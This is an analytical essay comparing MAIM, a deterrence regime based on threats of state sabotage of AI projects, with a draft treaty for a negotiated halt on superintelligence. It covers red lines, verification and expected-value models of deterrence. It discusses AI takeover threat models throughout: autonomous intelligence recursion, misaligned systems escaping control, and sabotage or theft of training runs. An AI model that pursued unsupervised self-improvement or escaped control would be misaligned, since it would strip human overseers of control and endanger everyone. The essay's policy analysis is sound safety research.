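# Would mutual threats of sabotage between AI powers halt superintelligence as a negotiated pause would?

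## What the two proposals forbid, and what would count as a halt

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which each state refrains from trying to dominate its rivals through artificial intelligence (AI) because it expects them to sabotage the attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, named MAIM and argued that it already exists. A negotiated halt, also called a pause or a moratorium, is an agreement between states to stop developing the most capable AI systems above set limits, backed by inspections and penalties.

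Both proposals respond to the fear that whoever builds superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could use it to overpower everyone else or could lose control of it. Supporters of a halt want governments to stop frontier development, which is the training and improvement of the most capable AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep one another's projects within reach of sabotage, so that nobody dares to take the most dangerous step. If the threats had the same effect as the agreement, states could avoid years of negotiation. Whether they would depends first on which activities each proposal forbids, and the proposals differ on this more than their shared aim suggests.

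### Recursion and deterrence

Developers train a modern AI model by using computers to adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until its output improves. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialised chips. The number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run is a common measure of a model's scale. Progress comes from larger runs and from better algorithms, which let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations.

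AI already helps human researchers find those methods. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" only for fully autonomous research, in which many AI systems design their successors. In their example, one AI does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, and its owner makes 10,000 copies. In theory the copies could do the work of a million researchers, although experiments also need chips and time, which could slow them considerably. They note that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

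A lead of a few months might then grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, makes this point in response to those who note that American and Chinese models are only months apart. A state that started a recursion could leap ahead before its rival could catch up by ordinary means. Humans would also supervise the recursion very little, so they could plausibly lose control of the result.

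The name MAIM alludes to nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD). During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept so many nuclear weapons that enough would survive a first strike to destroy the attacker, so neither could gain by striking first. This balance required both to remain vulnerable, because a country with an effective missile shield might have felt free to attack. They therefore agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 to limit their missile defences to two sites each, and later to one.

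Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm beyond the failure of the act, from deterrence by denial, which makes the act likely to fail. Prison sentences deter burglars by punishment, while good locks deter them by denial. MAD works by punishment, since a state under nuclear attack can no longer prevent the attack and can only retaliate. MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja describe it, relies on pre-emption, which is mostly denial. A rival disables the project before it succeeds, and the prospect of this discourages the builder whether or not anyone could prove who was responsible. MAIM can therefore keep superintelligence from being built in two ways: the builder never tries, or it tries and a rival wrecks the work. Only the first resembles a halt that states have agreed to.

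### The threat and its upkeep

The argument for MAIM begins with a state whose rival is close to building superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may acquire weapons and defences that nobody can match, perhaps even the means to disarm a nuclear power. If the rival loses control, the system endangers every country, including the rival's own. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the threatened state has reason to intervene in either case and need not work out which is more likely. Promises would do little to reassure it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia, for example, would take no comfort in an American assurance of peaceful use, and they expect that even a builder's allies would worry about a loss of control.

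States would escalate their interventions in stages, starting with espionage. The next stage would be covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers interfere with a model's training so that it performs poorly. States could then move to open cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's power supply or cooling, and then to physical attacks on the data centre itself. In the gravest circumstances, they might widen the conflict to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call any attack on a rival's AI project a maiming attack. They treat physical strikes as a last resort, and they state in an appendix that they are describing a dynamic between states and do not advocate attacks.

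In their view this regime needs no founding treaty, because it is the default. Hendrycks and Khoja give practical reasons. Frontier data centres hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off so much heat that a builder could not easily put them underground. Most AI companies guard their secrets poorly against a well-resourced state. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful government could block them for months or years. A builder that tried to guard against all of this would fall behind competitors that spent the money on research. Deterrence then requires only that governments understand the position they are in. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, the Center for AI Safety's summary for general readers, the threat of intervention alone could be enough.

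The claim that MAIM exists by default is an inference from states' motives and the vulnerability of their data centres. These are good grounds for thinking that states could interfere with one another's projects and would sometimes want to, but they don't show whether any government has held back for fear of interference.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect MAIM to need upkeep, as nuclear deterrence did, and take the ABM Treaty as their model. They want states to make the escalation ladder common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want states to build data centres far from cities and to refrain from fortifying them, since a rival could take fortification as preparation for a bid for dominance. A larger stock of cyber weapons would reduce the temptation to use missiles, and controls on chip smuggling would keep the technology from actors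 whom threats do not deter. Rivals would also open their projects to some inspection, since a state that can see what a data centre does is less likely to attack one that only serves consumers.

Several of these measures are hard to imagine without agreements. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, writing that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties but more stable forms include verification and enforcement. MAIM therefore becomes more like arms control as states make it more stable.

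### Postponing superintelligence while progress continues

In their account of deterrence, Hendrycks and colleagues foresee a stalemate that "postpones the emergence of superintelligence". In their conclusion, they write that their measures "do not halt but stabilize progress". The two statements are compatible if we distinguish superintelligence from frontier development. Fear of sabotage could delay superintelligence by keeping companies from handing their research over to machines, while they continued to train larger and better models under human direction.

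Two other features of the paper support this reading. Its table of policy options lists "Pause AI" separately from the programme it recommends, as a stricter choice. That programme also combines deterrence with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and making a country more competitive in AI. The last aim would make little sense for a state that had stopped developing AI.

Some readers have nevertheless taken MAIM for something close to a halt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that favours cooperation over a race, describes MAIM as a situation in which nobody builds superintelligence and each side slows its own development as well as its adversary's. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, summarised the theory as a way the world could perhaps avoid developing superintelligence for a time.

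In their later defence of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja claim less for it than either summary does. They hold that the regime "does not need to prevent ASI development" (artificial superintelligence) to be useful. They hope it will hold off destabilising forms of that development for some years, until states can move to a deterrence regime that they can verify more reliably. A rival that presses on regardless must spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research. The threat of sabotage also pushes it towards methods that other states find less alarming than a recursion. This second effect changes the kind of development but need not reduce the amount.

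Hendrycks and Khoja single out recursion as a red line, an act that will bring a response. In recursion, a huge fleet of AI systems engineers the next generation without human direction. Beyond that red line, they defend a degree of strategic ambiguity, which critics regard as a fatal weakness. They also allow that states could later add earlier red lines, with a wider margin of safety, once they had built the means to observe one another. These could make the prohibition much broader, but MAIM does not include them.

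MAIM's planned ending confirms how narrow its present prohibition is. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades. They imagine a period of economic growth and improving relations in which states reach superintelligence together through a slow intelligence recursion, under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated division of the benefits. The plan therefore ends with the act that MAIM now deters, which becomes acceptable because it is slow and no state does it alone. Governments would still have to agree on how low the tolerance for risk should be and who would judge it.

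"Superintelligence Strategy" considers a moratorium and rejects it. It argues that supporters of a voluntary pause assume the major powers would stand down once tests revealed hazardous capabilities, when armed forces want exactly those capabilities. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own, and without a threat of force behind the treaty, some state would eventually break it. Hendrycks and Khoja make the point more mildly, doubting that wary rivals would accept voluntary halts without a robust way to detect and prevent violations. These are serious objections to a pause that rests on good faith, but they apply much less to an agreement that provides for inspectors and permits the use of force. The most detailed proposals for a halt have since included both.

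### The terms of a negotiated halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains fifteen draft treaty articles with commentary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that considers human extinction a likely result of superintelligence if development continues on its present course. They offer the text as an illustration for governments to renegotiate, and its numbers as best guesses.

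The draft defines superintelligence as any AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so under Article II anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. They limit computation instead because it can be measured. They also want the halt to begin before anyone creates systems that could automate AI research, so they set the limits well below that point.

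The main limit is the Strict Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, above which nobody may train a model. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must disclose its code and data in advance, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs need no permission. Models from before the agreement can stay in use, but nobody may train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The supervising body can grant exemptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

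These limits are below the training compute of frontier models in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August of that year, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by Scher and colleagues' count between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴. Their developers could not lawfully repeat those training runs. The draft would therefore do more than freeze development, since new general models would have to be trained with less compute than many that people already use. It would not ban AI entirely, because existing services such as ChatGPT could continue to operate.

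Limiting only the size of training runs would not stop capabilities from advancing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the legal maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP carried out *t* years from now would achieve what takes 10²⁴ × 3ᵗ FLOP today, or about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP after four years. A single invention can also cause a sudden drop. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

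The draft therefore restricts research, though its drafters say they are not excited about doing so. States would prohibit or supervise work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on ways to train across scattered sites that monitors cannot reach, and on more powerful chips and ways of making them. Nor could they fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal. MAIM has no such restrictions. Its recursion red line allows human researchers to develop anything, provided they do not hand the research over to machines.

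Chip controls help enforce the other limits. Any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days, where inspectors and sensors would monitor its use. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations, the threshold above which runs require permission, and about two years to perform 10²⁴, the threshold above which they are forbidden. Someone with a smaller, undeclared cluster could therefore pass the first threshold but would find it impractical to pass the second. Governments would track new chips from the factory onward and normally refuse sales to countries outside the agreement. They could also cap annual production to prevent a state from stockpiling chips for a breakout, a rapid attempt to gain a decisive capability before anyone can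 respond.

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would run the monitoring and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the Director-General could change a threshold immediately, but the change would last at most thirty days without the Council's approval. Other states would join under rules that the two powers control. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as reflecting where the capacity to build frontier AI lies.

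A suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to clarify, and the Council can then order more monitoring, demand the surrender of hardware or call for sanctions. Article XII, "Protective Actions", lets a member state go further when there is credible evidence that anyone, including a state that never signed, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits. The member state may sabotage the project by cyber means, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. Such action must be proportionate and a last resort. The acting state must publish its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop, and the other members undertake not to retaliate. It does not have to ask the Council first, but the Council reviews whether the action complies with the article.

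This article makes the two proposals much more alike than their names suggest. Scher and colleagues call it a "deterrence regime" and consider it core to the agreement's effectiveness. They also note that concentrating chips in known places makes them easier to disable, which strengthens deterrence by denial. A negotiated halt of this kind keeps most of MAIM's escalation ladder and adds a written rule about what will provoke a response, which MAIM would leave for states to work out through signals and talks.

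The agreement has no expiry date. A state may withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it must give up its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or make them inoperable, and after leaving it can still face Protective Actions. A determined state may leave anyway and accept the consequences, as North Korea did when it withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a case Scher and colleagues discuss.

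They expect the halt to last as long as the danger does, potentially for decades. They suggest that it could be lifted once alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) had a years-long record of success, there was an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, misuse and proliferation were strongly controlled, and a cautious development project was in place under global monitoring. Governments might also want answers to unemployment or the concentration of power first. The draft leaves these conditions open to debate. They write that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, and they propose to build up to one in stages, beginning with transparency measures.

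### Sabotage as a halt without cooperation

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda that MIRI published six months before the draft treaty, compares a halt with a regime of threats. It sketches four paths that governments might take. In one, they build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical capacity to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide, which leads to a global Halt. Another, "Threat of Sabotage", closely follows MAIM. In the third, the United States races for superintelligence in a national project, and in the fourth, governments largely leave AI companies alone.

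Barnett and Scher describe Threat of Sabotage as "creating a halt through threats", whereas the Off Switch relies on cooperation. Countries would interfere with any AI development they perceived as dangerous and so keep AI below some danger threshold. This prohibition is broader than the one Hendrycks and his co-authors emphasise, because it covers whatever a rival finds threatening. One of Barnett and Scher's examples of a red line is training a model with advanced hacking ability. Elsewhere, they list the scenario's advantage as "slower AI development", which is a weaker claim than a halt. They say that thinking about the scenario is at an early stage and that they are uncertain how it would work in practice.

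Threats of sabotage can work only if a state can detect and disrupt a dangerous project before it reaches a decisive advantage. Security in AI laboratories would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to get through. States could improve the odds of stopping a project in time by admitting monitors, or by dismantling data centres and chip factories so that a breakout would take longer. Barnett and Scher observe that with enough of these changes, the regime would resemble their Off Switch.

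The agenda rates each scenario against four risks:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in of power or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher explain the medium rating for loss of control with an example. Even if the United States and China credibly renounced any attempt to dominate each other, they might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons. Barnett and Scher think this would probably be safer than an international arms race, but either country could still build a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers never intended, which could cause a catastrophe. The rating for war is high because sabotage could escalate.

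The ratings are the judgement of two authors who openly favour a halt, and they are based on reasoning from descriptions of the scenarios, not on a model or data. The low rating for the risk of war under a halt deserves particular caution because it applies to a world where the agreement has largely succeeded. Scher later co-wrote a treaty that authorises air strikes on data centres as a last resort, and the risk of war under that treaty would depend on how often somebody tested that threat. The comparison is most useful for explaining why the dangers differ. Threats address a rival's fear of domination but leave other motives for building superintelligence in place.

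### A test for what counts as a halt

A "halt" can be partial or complete. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sketches how rival powers could ease the pressure to race, and notes that states might restrict training only enough to slow it down or might stop it entirely. A regime of threats could likewise suppress one dangerous technique or freeze a whole industry. It would do what a negotiated halt would do if it stopped frontier development in general, bound everyone capable of it, lasted until the danger had passed, and allowed a restart on grounds of safety. It may meet only some of these conditions.

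| | MAIM | Negotiated halt (November 2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| **What activity stops** | Bids for dominance, above all an intelligence recursion; other frontier development continues unless a rival finds it threatening | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, further training of older models above 10²³, and research that advances general AI |
| **Who is bound** | Any state that believes a capable rival would attack its project; companies only through their exposure to attack or their government's caution | Member states and everyone in their jurisdiction; outsiders face export controls and possible force |
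| **For how long** | While projects remain visible and vulnerable; the authors hope for some years | Unlimited, potentially decades; withdrawal on twelve months' notice |
| **What permits a restart** | States' agreement to a slow, supervised recursion, or a shift in power that removes the threat | Decisions by the Executive Council, with progress in alignment and controls on misuse among the suggested conditions |
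| **Who decides on a breach** | Each rival for itself | The Executive Council, though a member may act first on credible evidence |
| **Planned ending** | Superintelligence through a joint recursion | Cautious development under global monitoring |

The two regimes would treat an ordinary training run very differently. Suppose an American company trains a model to sell to businesses, using 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the Strict Threshold. Its staff design the model with help from AI systems that don't do research independently.

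Under the draft agreement, the run would be illegal from the start, whatever the company intends. The United States would have to prevent it, and the same rule would bind a Chinese competitor. The ban would stay in force until the Executive Council raised the threshold or granted an exemption, which China could veto.

Under MAIM, the run would normally go ahead. It involves no recursion, and the inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend are partly meant to reassure rivals about such projects. China might still judge the model threatening and sabotage its training, since MAIM leaves that judgement to each state. The company would then lose a model, but no rule would bind it, and it could repair the damage and start again the next day, for as long as it was willing to accept the risk. So nothing would have stopped in the sense of the first question, and the other three questions would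 barely apply.

A defender of MAIM can answer that the run does no harm in itself, and that stopping it would forfeit real benefits to avoid a later danger. Supporters of a halt reply that the run produces a larger model, and each larger model may be the first that can do AI research alone. Barnett and Scher warn that once such a model exists, a breakout might take very little time even with limited computing power, which would deprive rivals of the warning their threats depend on. States might then have to delete the model and go back to weaker ones, and it would be difficult to verify that they had.

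## Whether the threat would deter: arguments from deterrence theory

A threat of sabotage can take the place of an agreement only if the state that hears it decides not to build. Scholars of deterrence have long asked when threats have this effect, mostly with invasions and nuclear weapons in mind. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which appeared a month after *Superintelligence Strategy*, turned their answers into a checklist. It draws on the work of Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Applied to a builder that wants superintelligence and a rival that wants to stop it, the checklist has seven conditions:

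1. The builder cannot do what the rival fears without crossing a red line.
2. The rival can monitor the line.
3. The rival can communicate the line clearly.
4. The builder believes that the rival is able to carry out its threat.
5. The builder believes that the rival is willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the builder stands to gain.
7. The builder's leaders respond sufficiently to costs and benefits.

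The United States and China would each be both a builder and a rival. MIRI concludes that MAIM falls short on most of these points and its worst problem is the red line. MIRI favours a halt, so it had reason to look for faults, but researchers who do not propose a halt have raised many of the same objections.

### Recursion as the red line

The clearest red line in MAIM is an intelligence recursion. MIRI objects that this is the last point at which a rival could react. Under MAIM, a company may let AI systems write software on their own, and the same systems could start doing AI research with little outward change. Some researchers also think a recursion could run too fast for outsiders to identify and interrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time for sabotage.

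Whether months are enough depends on how the rival would use them. Under MAIM's escalation ladder, the rival starts with mild measures and waits to see whether the builder relents. If a recursion speeds up research tenfold, each month of waiting gives the builder ten months of ordinary progress. The rival would have time for these steps if the recursion took two years, but if it took three months, the rival would be under pressure to skip the mild measures, which are meant to keep a dispute from becoming a war.

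A builder could also approach the line gradually. Strategists call this "salami slicing": a state takes many small steps, none of which seems worth a fight. AI systems already speed up human researchers and take over more of the work with each generation, so fully autonomous research may have no clear starting date. A company could keep a few people to approve experiments and claim it had never crossed the line. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney make the contrast with nuclear deterrence central to their critique. They point out that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack.

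Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not require precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also constrain people despite using loose words such as "reasonable". Delaney's later restatement of the debate in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds the example of Russian aircraft that stray into NATO airspace. Russia does not know exactly when a NATO country will shoot, but the risk still restrains it.

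These examples show that a state can leave undefined how serious an offence is. In each, however, the offence itself is visible, because the lights go out or a jet appears on radar. Under MAIM, a rival may be unsure whether an offence has occurred at all. A builder that does not know where the line is may stay well back from it, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope. Or it may carry on because it suspects that its rival could not tell if it crossed the line.

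Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat triggered by "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches people at most kinds of work) would be too vague to shape anyone's expectations. They want governments to sharpen the lines through continuing talks, and if talks fail, they expect the builder to learn from early acts of sabotage that it has gone too far. But sabotage at the bottom of the escalation ladder is covert. An engineer whose model performs poorly may blame a software fault, and then the builder's government learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate.

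Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, since the threat depends on a line that the rival can monitor, and the rival cannot monitor it without the inspections. To get inspections in the first place, the rival might have to threaten harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, and states would have good reason to resist such blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a more gradual path, in which states begin with what their spies can see and add verification later. The problem is then less circular than MIRI suggests, but the regime is still weakest at the start, when the rival has to rely on espionage alone. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

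### The dilemma of an earlier line

One obvious fix is to draw the line earlier, at the development of models that could run a recursion if their owners allowed it, but MIRI finds that this creates new difficulties. AI abilities tend to advance together, so a model that leads the field in programming will probably also be better at AI research, whatever its makers intended. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and they can considerably improve a finished model through further training or through software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. A line that caught every model capable of AI research would therefore have to cover frontier models in general.

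MAIM's supporters face a dilemma over where to draw the red line. If they draw it at recursion, companies can keep training larger and more capable models, and the rival has to catch the final step before the builder completes it. If they draw it early enough to leave a comfortable margin, it must cover general capability, and the regime effectively becomes a halt.

MIRI chooses the early line and suggests that states draw it at advanced chip manufacture or the concentration of chips in data centres, which they can observe and disrupt more easily. It accepts that this would delay some benefits of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja leave the choice open, since they would let states add earlier lines once those states can observe one another.

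States could take a middle course by restricting what developers do with their chips but not the size of their models. Inspectors would check that data centres were serving customers and not running thousands of automated researchers. Ordinary development could continue, and they would detect a recursion early. But the inspectors would need access to the data centres, and spies and satellites could hardly do the same job. The most promising way out of the dilemma therefore requires an agreement, though a more modest one than a halt.

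### Whether the builder would believe the threat

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states could carry out sabotage because today's data centres are concentrated and poorly secured. MIRI accepts that attacks would do damage but doubts they would do enough. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they might well notice interference and restore a copy saved before it began. Code that destroys hardware may reach only part of its target. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Physical attacks are limited in the same way. According to Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

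MAIM's central threat is that the project will fail. If sabotage only slows the project, the builder faces a setback it can plan for. A delay may still satisfy the rival, which can use the time to catch up and so escape domination. There would then be two states at the frontier instead of one.

Stealing a rival's AI model could narrow the gap between two states at less risk than sabotage. For this reason, a defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, described stealing a model's weights as arguably a type of maiming attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND thinks that Chinese leaders might prefer theft. They could let American companies do the pioneering work, steal the results, and rely on China to use them more effectively. Sabotage would then be counterproductive,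 because it would destroy what they hoped to copy.

The rival's willingness to attack is at least as uncertain as its ability. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments now regard training an AI model as legitimate business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage, and MAIM would require them to change their minds. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to follow strategic realities, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may well change, but nobody knows whether they would change before the first recursion.

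The rival must also consider how the builder would respond. Wildeford and Delaney point to the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American warning to show that ambiguous threats work. If the warning does work, it may also protect American data centres from the more destructive cyberattacks on MAIM's escalation ladder.

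Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including clear attribution of an attack and a retaliatory force likely to survive it. They find most of these features absent or uncertain in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this is the wrong standard because pre-emption doesn't require a surviving arsenal or proof of who did what.

They are right about covert sabotage. Anonymity even helps the saboteur, because the builder cannot easily threaten to retaliate against an unknown attacker. The editors of Kreps and colleagues discuss this difficulty. The argument is weaker for open attacks such as missile strikes, because the source would be obvious and the attacker would have to expect a response in kind.

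In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that appears harmless. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. The exception would be clear evidence that the other side's leading systems were going through an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. A government might then accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

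If this is correct, the dilemma over red lines gets worse. The threat of force would do the most good at the early line, but it is least believable there and most believable at the late line, when a recursion is visibly under way. An agreement could partly solve this problem. Once governments had publicly accepted a limit on training, breaking it would no longer look harmless, and a response would be easier to justify.

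James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, questions whether superintelligence would be worth such risks. He argues that advanced AI is unlikely to make a disarming nuclear strike reliable against a well-prepared opponent. The defender could use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably and keep its systems off any network, and the attacker could never rehearse the operation under real conditions. A nuclear state could then resist coercion even from a far more advanced power. Governments that accepted Fearon's argument would see less to gain from building superintelligence and less reason to attack anyone who tried. Mueller cautions that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, whether or not they are right.

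### What the builder loses

Even a builder that takes the threat seriously may go ahead. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a 2025 commentary on the MAIM paper, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr observe that a state loses its programme whether it halts the project itself or a rival sabotages it. The two outcomes have "essentially the same costs", so the builder risks little by trying.

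A simple illustration, with invented numbers, makes the objection more exact. Suppose that success is worth *V* to the builder, that a sabotaged project costs it *C*, that the rival adds a punishment *P*, and that stopping is worth zero. If the chance of sabotage is *p*, an attempt is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *p*(*C* + *P*) on average. The builder does better to stop only if this is negative, which requires

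*p* > *V* / (*V* + *C* + *P*).

With *V* = 100, *C* = 5 and no punishment, the chance of sabotage must be above about 95% to deter. With a punishment of 95, it only has to be above 50%.

The weaker threat would still not deter a builder that can keep trying. If every project faces a 90% chance of sabotage, the builder will lose nine projects on average before one succeeds. Those failures add up to a loss of 45, but the success leaves it 55 ahead overall, provided it has time for that many attempts.

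A rival that cannot make failure almost certain therefore has to make it more painful, by attacking things the builder values apart from the project. This moves the regime from denial towards punishment. MIRI expects the same shift and considers it dangerous, because strategists generally regard credible denial as more stable and less likely to escalate. In the illustration, a punishment of 95 is nearly as large as the value of superintelligence, and for a state that hopes to dominate the world, harm of that size would resemble a major war. Attribution also matters again, because the builder has no reason to stop unless it connects the harm with its AI project.

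The required chance changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|
| Basic case: *V* = 100, *C* = 5, *P* = 0 | 95% |
| Punishment added: *P* = 95 | 50% |
| The builder must also spend 20 on protection, whether or not an attack comes | 76% |
| Its leaders see a 45% chance that the finished system escapes control, and count that as a loss of 100 | 67% |
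| It can instead pursue ordinary AI development worth 60, which an attack on a recursion would also destroy | 38% |

Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to the objection about costs applies to several of these cases. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that a state pursues superintelligence at all costs, and argue that MAIM would still help. The state would have to pay for protection, and by ignoring every warning it would show others that its intentions were hostile, so they could plan accordingly. However, protection lowers both the required chance of sabotage in the table and the chance that sabotage succeeds, so the builder may be better off.

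Their stronger point is that the threat can steer a state towards less alarming methods, which gives the builder a third option besides recursion and giving up. If it can keep a valuable AI programme by behaving well, it has much more to lose, and even a 38% chance of sabotage may be enough to deter it. This depends on the attack destroying the ordinary programme too. If the attack would damage only the recursion, the required chance goes back up to 89%. The reply therefore answers a good part of the objection, but only by allowing frontier development to continue as the reward for restraint. Because MAIM allows this development, it is easier to uphold than a halt enforced by threats alone, but it is not itself a halt.

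Fear of losing control also reduces the need for threats. If leaders in the illustration put the chance of losing control above 50%, they would have no reason to attempt a recursion, even if nobody planned to stop them. But they would still have reason to worry about a rival that was more confident in its engineers.

### A rival that will not stop

So far, stopping has been worth zero, which assumes that a state is safe once it stops. Suppose instead that the builder expects its rival to continue, and that a rival's victory would mean a loss of 100 for the builder. It suffers this loss whether it stops or its project is sabotaged, so the advantage of success over stopping doubles. The chance of sabotage needed to deter it rises from 95% to 98% without punishment, and from 50% to 67% with a punishment of 95.

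The mutual part of MAIM matters most here, because a builder that stops can still sabotage its rival. If that sabotage would succeed nine times out of ten, the builder's expected loss from stopping would fall from 100 to 10, and the required chance with punishment would drop back to about 52%. States may therefore accept restraint under MAIM because they trust their own ability to stop the other side, even if they don't trust anything it tells them. The arrangement becomes fragile if one state's project is much better protected, since stopping would then be too risky for the other.

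A threat is also easier to accept from a state that restrains itself. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing to advance its own. But if China were worried enough about superintelligence to attack, it would probably also agree to limit its own development in return for American restraint. The two governments would then have the beginnings of a negotiated halt, and each would want a way to check that the other was complying.

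*Against racing to AGI* rejects the premise that an opponent will race no matter what, and takes no position on what a state should do if it is certain of this. It argues that no state is bound to race, and cites research that found no public evidence, as of 2025, of a Chinese race to AGI. It also argues that a government that starts racing gives others a reason to follow. Believing that a rival will never stop can therefore help make it true, which is a danger for any regime that keeps governments watching for signs of a race.

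All of this assumes that leaders weigh costs and benefits, the last condition on MIRI's checklist. MIRI does not require perfect rationality and thinks ordinary caution could help MAIM, since leaders might refuse a gamble that is favourable on average but would most likely end in an enormous loss. It weighs this against the fear of subjugation, domestic political pressure, and the position of private companies, which do most of the work at the frontier. A government may let its companies continue because it fears that any intervention would make it lose the lead. MIRI also doubts that either power is content with its present position, and dissatisfied states are harder to deter from trying to change the status quo.

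Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe a state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected the response they describe. They may be right, but this is a prediction about leaders who think their country's survival is at stake, and deterrence theory alone cannot confirm it.

### How much restraint to expect

Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he estimates a 60% chance that it would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it took such action, he estimates a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The product is about 25%, which Delaney gives as the probability that the dynamics of MAIM slow AI by six months or more.

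By his own definitions, the chance of such a delay should be higher, at 42% (70% × 60%), because the second step already includes the delay. The 25% is the chance that the United States also gives way. In the remaining 17%, attacks set the American programme back but it continues anyway. These figures are one researcher's judgements, and the steps are not fully independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. Even so, they show that a sympathetic analyst is far from treating MAIM as a halt. Six months is short compared with the decades a negotiated halt might last, and Delaney thinks a longer standoff would depend on verification.

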